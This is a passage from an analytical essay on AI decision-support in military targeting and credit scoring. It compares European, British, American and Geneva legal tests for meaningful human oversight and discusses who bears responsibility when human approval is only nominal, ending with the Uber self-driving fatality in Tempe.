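An automatic check can make reviewers less careful. If software flagged 90% of the wrong sites and 5% of the right ones on the list of 1,000 targets with ten wrongly recorded sites, it would raise about 59 flags, of which nine would be correct. The check would be very valuable, since only one wrong site would remain among the 941 unflagged targets. But reviewers would find that about six flags in seven were false alarms, and might start to dismiss them. They might also stop looking at unflagged targets altogether, as Skitka's students did with the gauges when their aid was silent. The military could find out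 whether reviewers do either by running a seeded error test, with old records of converted buildings added to a practice list.

Maven still cannot correct the military's main intelligence databases. If an analyst takes a school off today's list and nobody updates the record, the school can come back on the next list. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that bad intelligence will lead to more deadly errors.

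Witnesses at a congressional hearing on AI targeting on 16 September 2026 raised a broader version of this worry. They warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI has shaped (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### The case for faster targeting

Officers and companies who favour these systems argue that a modern war produces far more drone footage, satellite images and reports than any staff can read, and that a commander who works through them too slowly will miss mobile launchers that are about to fire. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior American officials said they relied on Maven in Iran to identify the most important targets and to help choose weapons for them. On this view, the software did its job at Barisha because it detected a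 vehicle that tired people watching another screen had missed. If the vehicle had been carrying armed men, the detection could have saved the raiding party.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University, described how an American Army corps used Maven in exercises. With Maven, about 20 people could reportedly match the output of the targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had needed more than 2,000.

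Supporters also argue that the technology protects civilians. A Palantir spokesperson told the Intercept and Airwars that Maven's "superior technology" is critical to deterrence, to avoiding wars and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The best version of this argument is that software can compare every target on a list with maps, school registers and recent images, and repeat the check an hour before the strike, which no staff could do by hand for 1,000 sites. This might well have identified the school in Minab.

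Little public evidence so far shows that these benefits have reached civilians. In Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. These figures, cited by Air Force Times, are old for software of this kind and probably understate what it can do now. They also measure how well it recognises objects in images, so they don't bear directly on Minab, where the failure was in a written record. Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat now at the Carnegie Endowment, made a different objection to O'Connor. He said militaries use the systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

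An armed force can use the hours that the software saves either to check targets or to hit more of them. If 100 of the people Maven makes unnecessary each worked one 12-hour shift on independent review, every target on a list of 1,000 would get 72 more minutes of checking. According to Bloomberg, Central Command had the faster list at Minab and went without the civilian-harm review.

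## Legal rules that depend on whether a human decided

The laws of war bind the people who plan and approve an attack, whatever software they use. So even if Petraeus is right that a person made the final decision at Minab, that does not make the strike lawful. But some other rules apply only when no human takes part in a decision, so an organisation can avoid them by involving a person.

Suppose a bank uses software to decide 100,000 loan applications a year, and the law gives extra rights to applicants when no person made the decision. Reviewing each application properly for 15 minutes would take 25,000 hours a year, or about 15 full-time employees. Clicking "confirm" on each one after five seconds would take 139 hours. If the law accepts both as human decisions, the bank can avoid its extra duties in less than 1% of the time a real review would take. The applicants are then worse off than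 if the bank had openly left the decision to the software, because they lose the extra rights without getting a real review.

### Europe's rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing". The right covers decisions that have legal effects or affect someone in a similarly significant way, such as refusing them a loan. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

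In guidelines finalised in February 2018, European regulators rejected a literal reading of "solely" in Article 22, under which a single human click would take a decision outside the article. They warned organisations against "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies a computer-generated profile without actually influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. For human involvement to count, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

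An auditor can check reviewers' authority and competence from a job description, but has to look at what they do to find out whether they considered the data. The guidelines set no minimum review time and require no seeded errors, so much depends on who has to prove that the review was real. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown this to be much more than a symbolic act, partly because it had not explained the reviewers' qualifications and knowledge. The ruling rightly puts the burden of proof on the company, since only the company has the records.

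### The SCHUFA judgment

It is harder to tell which step counts as the decision when two organisations are involved. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a lender refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a low score. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

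In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. Had the Court of Justice ruled otherwise, the applicant would have had no recourse, because the lender could say that its staff had decided and that it did not know how the score worked.

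The regulators' guidelines focus on what the reviewer does, while the judgment focuses on how much the machine's output influences the decision. The court's test is harder to evade by having a person sign off, but the court did not say how strong the influence has to be, and a refusal rate alone does not measure it. Suppose two lenders each refuse 970 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. In a trial on similar applications with the scores hidden, staff at the first lender refuse 600 and staff at the second refuse 940. The score changed the outcome for at least 370 people at the first lender, but perhaps for only 30 at the second, where the rest of the file usually led staff to refuse anyway.

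The judgment also makes an agency's duties depend on what its customers do. SCHUFA might sell the same score to a bank that studies each file and to a phone company that looks at nothing else, and only the second sale would involve an automated decision. An agency could have every customer sign a promise not to rely too heavily on the score, but unless someone checked, that promise would be no better evidence of a real human decision than a token approval.

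In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that an organisation could use the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. More companies could then automate openly, which would reduce the benefit of employing a token reviewer. But the proposed wording keeps "solely", so courts would still have to decide when a reviewer's involvement means that a decision is not solely automated.

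### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote its rules on automated decisions. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, as in credit scoring.

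The Act therefore addresses both token review, which concerned the regulators, and the machine's influence, which concerned the SCHUFA court, but it does not define "meaningful". Ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count. They could give companies a clear standard by ruling out a reviewer who sees only the score, but they could also declare a minimal review to be enough.

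Britain has made a larger change to what happens once a decision counts as automated. The EU starts from a ban with exceptions, whereas Britain now generally allows significant automated decisions and keeps the tight restrictions for those that use sensitive data, such as health records. In other cases the organisation has to tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. A British bank therefore has less reason to pretend that a person decided, since it can lawfully automate the decision, but more people may face automated decisions as a result.

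### Oversight as a design requirement

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, including many used in credit scoring, hiring and policing, and a company cannot avoid it just by having someone approve each result. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

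These requirements make oversight possible, but a system could meet them while its users approve everything. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard. The students in Skitka's study still followed more than 40% of wrong instructions after a briefing on how such errors happen.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities where this would be disproportionate. Separate verification matters because a second person who just copies the first won't catch any mistakes the first one missed.

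A company can still benefit under the Act from describing a machine's role as minor. A system in a high-risk area can be exempt if it does not materially influence the outcome, for example because it only does preparatory work. But a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk in these areas, so a credit agency could not use this exemption for its scores.

Duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

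None of this applies to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to the Act's preamble, international law is the better framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. Rules for targeting software therefore have to come from national governments or from negotiations in Geneva.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because no single level suits every weapon and situation. They also said that the policy does not require manual control.

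This flexibility is useful because the appropriate amount of judgement depends on the situation. If 20 missiles are approaching a frigate, it may be appropriate for nobody to judge each one, provided that a commander chose the automatic mode carefully. A building that a planner lists a week before an attack may call for several hours of judgement. But if nobody says in advance what is appropriate for a particular weapon, an auditor has no standard to test its use against. Commanders could fix this by writing down, for each system, who should judge what, on what evidence and for how long.

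The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Most such weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected, generally do not, so developers can avoid the senior review by giving the operator the job of selecting targets. The directive also exempts some supervised defences against sudden or overwhelming attacks, and this exemption probably covers the frigate's close-in gun.

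A decision-support system can fall outside these definitions because it recommends targets but does not fire at them. Suppose a program lists a building, an officer approves it after a glance, and a cruise missile flies to the coordinates. The program is not a weapon, and the missile is at most semi-autonomous because the officer selected its target. Neither needs the senior review, even though the officer added almost no judgement. If the program sent its targets straight to the missile, the combination would be an autonomous weapon and would normally need the review.

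### The Senate committee's text

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make "appropriate levels" more specific in its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), human operators would have to receive adequate monitoring data and be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon would also keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

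The framework covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so it might apply to targeting software that the directive leaves out, depending on how the final law defines the systems it covers. The records would be particularly useful because investigators could use them after a strike like the one on Minab to see whether the software had relied on an outdated entry. But a log of the machine's logic does not show what the officer looked at, so the law would need to require a record of that too.

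The text also calls on the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies and assigns realistic testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two thirds. A committee draft has no legal force until both chambers of Congress pass the same text and the president signs it.

The committee was much stricter on nuclear weapons. Its text would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". According to the Arms Control Association, the text does not ban AI from nuclear targeting, whereas a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. On a natural reading, the committee's text would also allow AI to issue a warning of attack. Petrov's computer could not launch anything either, but a president who received a false warning might have had only minutes to doubt it. The ban would leave the final decision to a human but would not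 ensure that the president had any evidence apart from the machine's.

### Human control in the Geneva drafts

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for 12 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Each of the treaty's protocols restricts a particular kind of weapon. Members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. Members adopted the most recent protocol in 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

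Campaigners want a treaty that guarantees "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. It usually means that people have enough understanding, time and power to determine how force is used. Diplomats later used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch said it cared less about the term than about what followed from it. It objected that the draft had an instruction for states to preserve human control but no clear ban on weapons that inherently lack it.

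By July 2026 the draft had a detailed paragraph on "human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists its main elements. A responsible chain of command would oversee the weapon. The type of target, area, duration and number of engagements would be limited. Only a human could change the targets or the mission, and it would have to be possible to deactivate the weapon. As listed, these elements do not require a person to approve each attack. They are closer to the limits a commander sets before switching on an automatic defence.

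The wording changed during the last week of expert talks, from 31 August to 4 September. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". Human Rights Watch had urged delegates to keep the wording so that "human" described both judgement and control. Under the new word order, a software limit on where a weapon may fly could count as control even if no person was supervising the flight.

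The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records the debate. Israel supported the change because the old phrase could suggest that someone must control the weapon continuously. It argued that people can also exercise judgement when they design a weapon, plan its mission or decide to activate it. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new on the understanding that humans would still exercise the control. Singapore objected to another proposal, that people keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. It pointed out that in air defence, threats may arrive within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene meaningfully.

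The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, partly agreed. It told delegates that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. This is a better test than whether someone pressed a button. The frigate's captain could pass it by activating the gun for ten minutes in an empty sector, while an officer who approved a strike without knowing who was in the building would fail.

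Delegates also disagreed about whether the listed measures were compulsory. The ICRC considered them a minimum, while Canada did not regard them as obligations that a state must meet in full. Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" could make safeguards optional, and that allowing "indirect" control could make human involvement "merely remote or procedural", as it is in a token approval.

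The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) is aptly subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", because delegations disagreed about the report. In den Bosch told a later meeting, recorded in United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that it requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law applicable in armed conflict. Austria replied that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Turkey had already said, in a United Nations transcript from the final day, that the phrase about control and human judgement creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

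### Which weapons the text covers

In the same United Nations transcript, in den Bosch explained that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, not on its purpose or primary function. This makes it harder to avoid the rules by adding an approval button. If a drone can find and attack targets by itself, the definition should cover it even when it is in a mode that requires an operator to approve each attack. A drone that physically cannot fire without approval would probably fall outside the definition.

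The chair also distinguished between a specific group of targets and a class of targets. If officers identify a particular tank formation and send a weapon against it, they have chosen the targets. If they set the weapon to search for tanks and it selects which ones to attack, the weapon still meets the definition of autonomous, because the officers chose only the type of target.

Decision-support software is a much larger gap. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, describes an integrated combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target. A program that only produces a list cannot engage a target, so a treaty with that definition would not have covered Lavender or Maven as people have described them, no matter how little the officers who approved their recommendations contributed.

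### Who wants a treaty

On 29 October 2026, 163 countries supported a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that called for negotiations on "an instrument" on autonomous weapons. Nine abstained, and the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel opposed it, according to Løvold. Fewer countries have supported a binding treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count from November. According to the legal news service Jurist, that count covers states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The two totals are compatible because an "instrument" could also be a set of voluntary guidelines.

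Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Panama argued at the September talks that human control is also needed to establish who is legally responsible when the use of a weapon breaks the law.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding rules that go further than the July draft. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk attacking civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. These objects stay military, whereas a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be carrying civilians again by the time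 a weapon finds it.

This second rule would reduce the number of uncertain cases but would not prevent misidentification. Missiles are military by nature, yet Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that their software had mislabelled as missiles.

The United States prefers voluntary norms. Russia told the September preparatory meeting that existing law applies in full, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that human control matters but each state should choose its form. Relying on existing law has some merit. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. This duty does not depend on the definition of an autonomous weapon, so it applies equally to a target from Maven and one from a paper map. The United States has not joined that protocol, but its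 military manual also requires feasible precautions.

The word "feasible" is a problem because an armed force that generates 1,000 targets a day and employs 40 reviewers may say that a longer check was not feasible, even though it chose both numbers. A treaty could require commanders to reduce the pace when reviewers cannot keep up. If each state chooses its own form of human control, as Russia wants, a state could decide that a 20-second approval is enough.

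The treaty's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. That week, ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control. According to Jurist, delegates gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Stop Killer Robots called the outcome the lowest common denominator.

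Both descriptions are fair. The group previously had to agree on elements of a possible instrument, and now it has to write one. But states that oppose a treaty can take part in the drafting for two years and still refuse to make the result binding. Because they can refuse, they may accept stronger wording on human control than they would in a treaty.

### Command instead of control

Some researchers think that "control" is the wrong thing to demand when machines act faster than people can follow. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that commanders use an "advance control directive" to decide beforehand, with time to deliberate, what an autonomous system may do, under what conditions and on whose responsibility. The proposal is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state while well which treatments they would accept if they became unable to decide.

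The frigate's captain might authorise automatic fire for the next two hours against objects approaching faster than 600 metres a second, below a set altitude and outside every air route. The captain would make a real decision about a class of cases without having to pretend to decide about each missile. This is Baum and Laux's anticipatory control, plus a document that names the person responsible.

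But a patient who signs a care directive accepts a risk to themselves, whereas a commander's directive puts other people at risk without their consent. A directive also covers only what its author foresaw. An order to strike "all confirmed military facilities on the list" would have included the school in Minab, because nobody expected the list to be wrong about it. And if commanders sign a standard text that lawyers or contractors wrote, they are still giving token approval, only earlier.

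A directive is probably better for air defence, where the alternative is often an approval that nobody has time to consider. It is a poor substitute for checking each target when the targets are buildings, because there is usually time to check them. A good directive for buildings would specify when a person must look again, for example whenever the record is more than a year old.

### One approval that took 20 seconds

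Suppose software sends an officer at a headquarters a recommendation to attack a building it has labelled a weapons store. The file contains six items, including a satellite image, the date of the database record and a map of nearby schools. The log shows that the officer opens only the satellite image and approves the target after 20 seconds. The officer has full authority to refuse, but has approved 396 of the previous 400 recommendations. An aircraft bombs the building an hour later.

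European data protection law would not apply to this military operation, but its tests can still be compared with the military ones.

| Test | Likely result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| European regulators' guidelines | Token | The officer ignored five of the six items |
| SCHUFA | The recommendation may itself be the decision | Approval nearly always follows it |
| UK Act | Probably not meaningful | The officer hardly examined the case |
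| AI Act, Article 14 | Could pass | The officer could understand and reject the output |
| Directive 3000.09 | No senior review | The software cannot fire, and a person selected the target |
| Senate committee's text | Could pass, if it covers the software | The officer could intervene and the system kept records |
| Geneva definition | Outside the rules | The software cannot engage a target |
| Duty to verify targets | Probably fails | Opening the other five items was feasible |

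Civil law has the best tests for recognising a token approval. Most military tests concern what the equipment can do or whether a person could intervene, so they give the same result whether the officer studied the file for an hour or never opened it. The duty to verify targets is the exception, but an investigator must obtain the log to apply it.

The SCHUFA result is less certain than it looks, because approving 99% of recommendations could mean blind acceptance or accurate software.

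The 20 seconds alone do not determine whether the approval meets the legal rules either. If the same officer had spent an hour on the file the previous afternoon, telephoned a colleague who knew the district, and used the 20 seconds only to confirm that nothing had changed, the approval would probably pass the regulators' guidelines and the UK test. The duty to verify would also be much easier to meet. The log entry for the approval would be identical, so the headquarters would also need to have recorded the previous afternoon's work.

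## Who answers when the human's part was nominal

Suppose the building the officer approved as a target in 20 seconds was a clinic, and the bomb killed 12 people. The database record was eight years old, from a time when the building did hold weapons. The file included the record's date, but the officer never opened the item that showed it. An investigation will start with the officer, whose name is in the log. Whether it should end with the officer depends on the kind of responsibility in question.

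| Kind | What it requires | Who can bear it | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal guilt | A prohibited act, usually with intent or knowledge | A person; in some countries also a company | Punishment |
| Command responsibility | Control over subordinates who commit crimes, reason to know of the crimes, and failure to prevent or punish them | A superior | Punishment |
| Civil liability | Harm through carelessness or a defective product; under strict liability, no fault | People, companies, public bodies | Compensation |
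| State responsibility | A breach of international law by the state's forces or officials | The state | Reparation |
| Moral blame | Knowledge of the relevant facts and the power to act differently | Anyone able to choose | Criticism, loss of trust |

### From the approver to the state

The approver probably committed no war crime. Deliberately attacking civilians is a crime, but this officer believed the building was a weapons store. In 2015 an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members but charged nobody with a crime, because it found that they had not meant to attack a hospital.

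Moral blame depends on why the officer took only 20 seconds. An officer who had half an hour chose not to look at the other five items. But if a commander wanted 100 decisions in 33 minutes, the officer had 20 seconds for each and couldn't have looked properly without falling behind. That officer might still be at fault for not objecting, but much less so.

The commander who set that pace had more power over the outcome, and perhaps more knowledge. Suppose the staff had warned that one in ten entries on the list was wrong but could not say which. The commander could honestly believe that any given target was probably lawful. But after 20 strikes there is an 88% chance that at least one hit the wrong place, and after 100 it is practically certain. A prosecutor would therefore have a better case against the policy than against any single strike.

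A commander does not commit a crime just by knowing the error rate, since every weapon sometimes hits the wrong thing. Much would depend on whether the commander could easily have lowered the rate, for example by having someone check the date of each record. Courts also differ on the state of mind they require. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, while the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires awareness that a result will follow in the ordinary course of events.

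Command responsibility fits these cases poorly because it applies to superiors who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. If the approver made an honest mistake, there was no crime to prevent, and software is not a subordinate whom a court can convict. The doctrine would apply if officers knowingly approved civilian homes as targets and their commander had reason to know but did nothing.

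The official who bought the software never saw the clinic's file, so what matters is the facts available when the contract was signed, such as whether anyone had measured the error rate or shown that reviewers could catch the errors. The official also had powers that nobody at the headquarters had, including the power to refuse delivery. Criminal law seldom covers such decisions, so the official is more likely to face moral blame or lose their job than to be prosecuted.

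A developer can be liable for defects it should have found and dangers it failed to mention. But under *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision, American defence contractors generally escape liability for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. That disclosure is also evidence that the official knew about the dangers.

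In theory, the state is the easiest to hold responsible. Under a rule dating from the Hague Convention of 1907, a state is responsible for all acts of its armed forces, so the families would not have to show which officer or program went wrong. They would still have to show that the state broke the law, and it could reply that it took every feasible precaution. They would also need a court that could hear the claim, but states usually have immunity in one another's courts, and American law excludes most claims arising from combat. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars to the families of Iranians who died on Flight 655, but only after Iran had taken the case to the International Court of Justice, and without admitting liability.

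### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that a machine can cause a harm for which nobody is fairly to blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gives an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.
2. The operator normally answers for a machine that works as specified, because the manual tells the operator what it will do. If it departs from the specification, the manufacturer answers.
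3. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.
4. Neither of them therefore has enough control to be responsible for what it does.
5. Society is unlikely to give up such machines, so there will be harms for which nobody is responsible.

Matthias illustrates the second step with an ordinary candle. If it burns down the house while someone is using it normally, the user is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. He then imagines a lift that learns traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost. The lift has rewritten its own settings, so the manufacturer could not have predicted the delay. Because a lift that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, those errors are different from ordinary product flaws.

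The fourth step is the weakest. The manufacturer could not predict that this executive would wait on this floor, but it could predict that somebody would sometimes wait too long, and it could have programmed a ten-minute limit. People can control a risk without foreseeing each harm. Matthias partly allows for this in a footnote accepting that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising their dangers.

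In another footnote, Matthias considers having a human expert check every output and take responsibility for it. The example is software that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. Matthias replies that if an expert were available for every machine, nobody would need the machine. That is true of the remote clinic but not of a targeting headquarters, which has experts and uses software because they are too slow. An expert at a headquarters can therefore sign off on every output without really judging it.

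Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, applies the argument to war and adds the moral premise that a war is just only if someone can bear responsibility for each death. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because guarding them would be a burden. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, and they could not control what it would decide after learning from experience. Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have left home. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose these victims. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer. Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to use the weapon if nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths.

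He expects human approval to avoid the problem until the speed of combat makes approval a handicap. But he also describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe, and asks whether the pilot is responsible for the attack if the icon is wrong. The frigate's officer is in the same position, as is anyone who gives token approval.

One reply is that someone always chose to deploy the system, and that person is responsible for what it does. A commander who fires long-range artillery accepts that some shells will land off target and answers for those too. Sparrow objects that this treats a weapon that selects its own targets as if it were merely inaccurate. He thinks that the more autonomous the weapon is, the less fair it is to blame the commander for what it does.

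The artillery comparison still fits cases in which human approval has become nominal. Lavender's users reportedly had an estimate of how often it was wrong, and the school in Minab was on the list because of an old record. Both cases can be explained without a machine that has purposes of its own. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply to Sparrow, denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle and calls his argument's assumptions incoherent. One way to press that charge is to ask whether the aircraft's "decision" is a genuine one. If it is, the aircraft seems to be something that could bear responsibility. If it is only the result of training and orders, the people to ask about it are those who trained and sent the aircraft.

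Another reply is that a person of high enough standing can agree beforehand to answer for whatever the machine does, which Champagne and Tonkens call "blank check" responsibility in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. This would give the families of the 12 dead someone to confront, and a general who had agreed to it might insist on better tests. But agreeing beforehand cannot make someone guilty of what they could not have foreseen or prevented. Punishing the general anyway would be unjust, and only a very rich general could pay the compensation.

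*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) summarises four kinds of responsibility gap described by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci. In a culpability gap, nobody is to blame. In a moral or public accountability gap, nobody can explain why the harm happened. In an active responsibility gap, nobody was in a position to prevent it. A blank cheque does little about the culpability gap, and it helps with the others only if the general learns enough about the system to explain it and has the power to stop it.

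*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a person who takes on the job of setting limits in advance is carrying out a duty, so no separate theory of responsibility is needed. The organisation using the system also has a duty to appoint a competent overseer, and the provider has a duty to supply a system that people can oversee. On this account there is no gap in responsibility, because several people are responsible at once. This describes the clinic well, since the commander set the pace, the official accepted an untested review process, and both could have done otherwise.

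When five people share a duty, each may assume that another is carrying it out. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* describes one remedy, a table that links each of a system's actions to particular engineers, operators, commanders and organisations. For the clinic, one row would name the person who had to keep the record up to date.

### The nearest person

In practice, people often blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the operator takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

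Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water because they thought there was too much of it. Their control room had no direct gauge for the level, and the tank they used to infer it gave a misleading reading. Managers had also ignored a pipe that had kept clogging for weeks. Yet early headlines blamed human error. After Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people, certification rules similarly shifted blame to the pilots. An autopilot counted as working properly if it gave the pilots the specified time to take over, so when the handover went wrong, the rules could only treat it as the pilots' failure.

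Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the resulting lawsuits were against the manufacturer. The technicians could not tell that the machine had malfunctioned, and the public heard about the accidents only after months of inquiry. Elish infers that moral crumple zones are most likely just after a well-publicised accident. There must also be an identifiable person to blame. The public does not know who approved the strike on Minab, so the statement that a human made the final decision has so far protected the system without harming any particular officer.

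*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) predicts the same pattern with newer AI. If a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous combination of drugs, the blame may go to the nurse whose job is now to catch its mistakes, while the provider disclaims responsibility for any resulting harm.

### The death in Tempe

Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, but wrote before the safety inquiry had finished. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, published its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019. It suggests that the task of the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was possible, even though the software gave a warning only at the last moment. Her job was to watch the road without waiting for a warning, and the NTSB calculated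 that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to react in time to prevent the crash. Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television programme.

The report also describes how Uber had made the car depend on its operator. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and discarded her earlier positions each time. It could not anticipate a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, though Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and drivers had encountered such pedestrians. With 1.2 seconds left, it detected an imminent crash. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second to avoid false alarms, and then not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the crash. Uber had also switched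 off the Volvo's own emergency braking, which might have prevented the collision or made it less severe.

About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. It had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the footage. The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. Among the contributing factors, it listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight. It also found that long distraction is a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a machine that seldom fails. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, each car had two operators again, a camera that raised an alert if the driver looked away, and Volvo's automatic emergency braking switched on.

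The legal outcome was much more one-sided. In a March 2019 letter, Polk (2019), the county attorney who reviewed the case, found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no further reasons. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family, according to Meyer (2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, Arizona State Law Journal). She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

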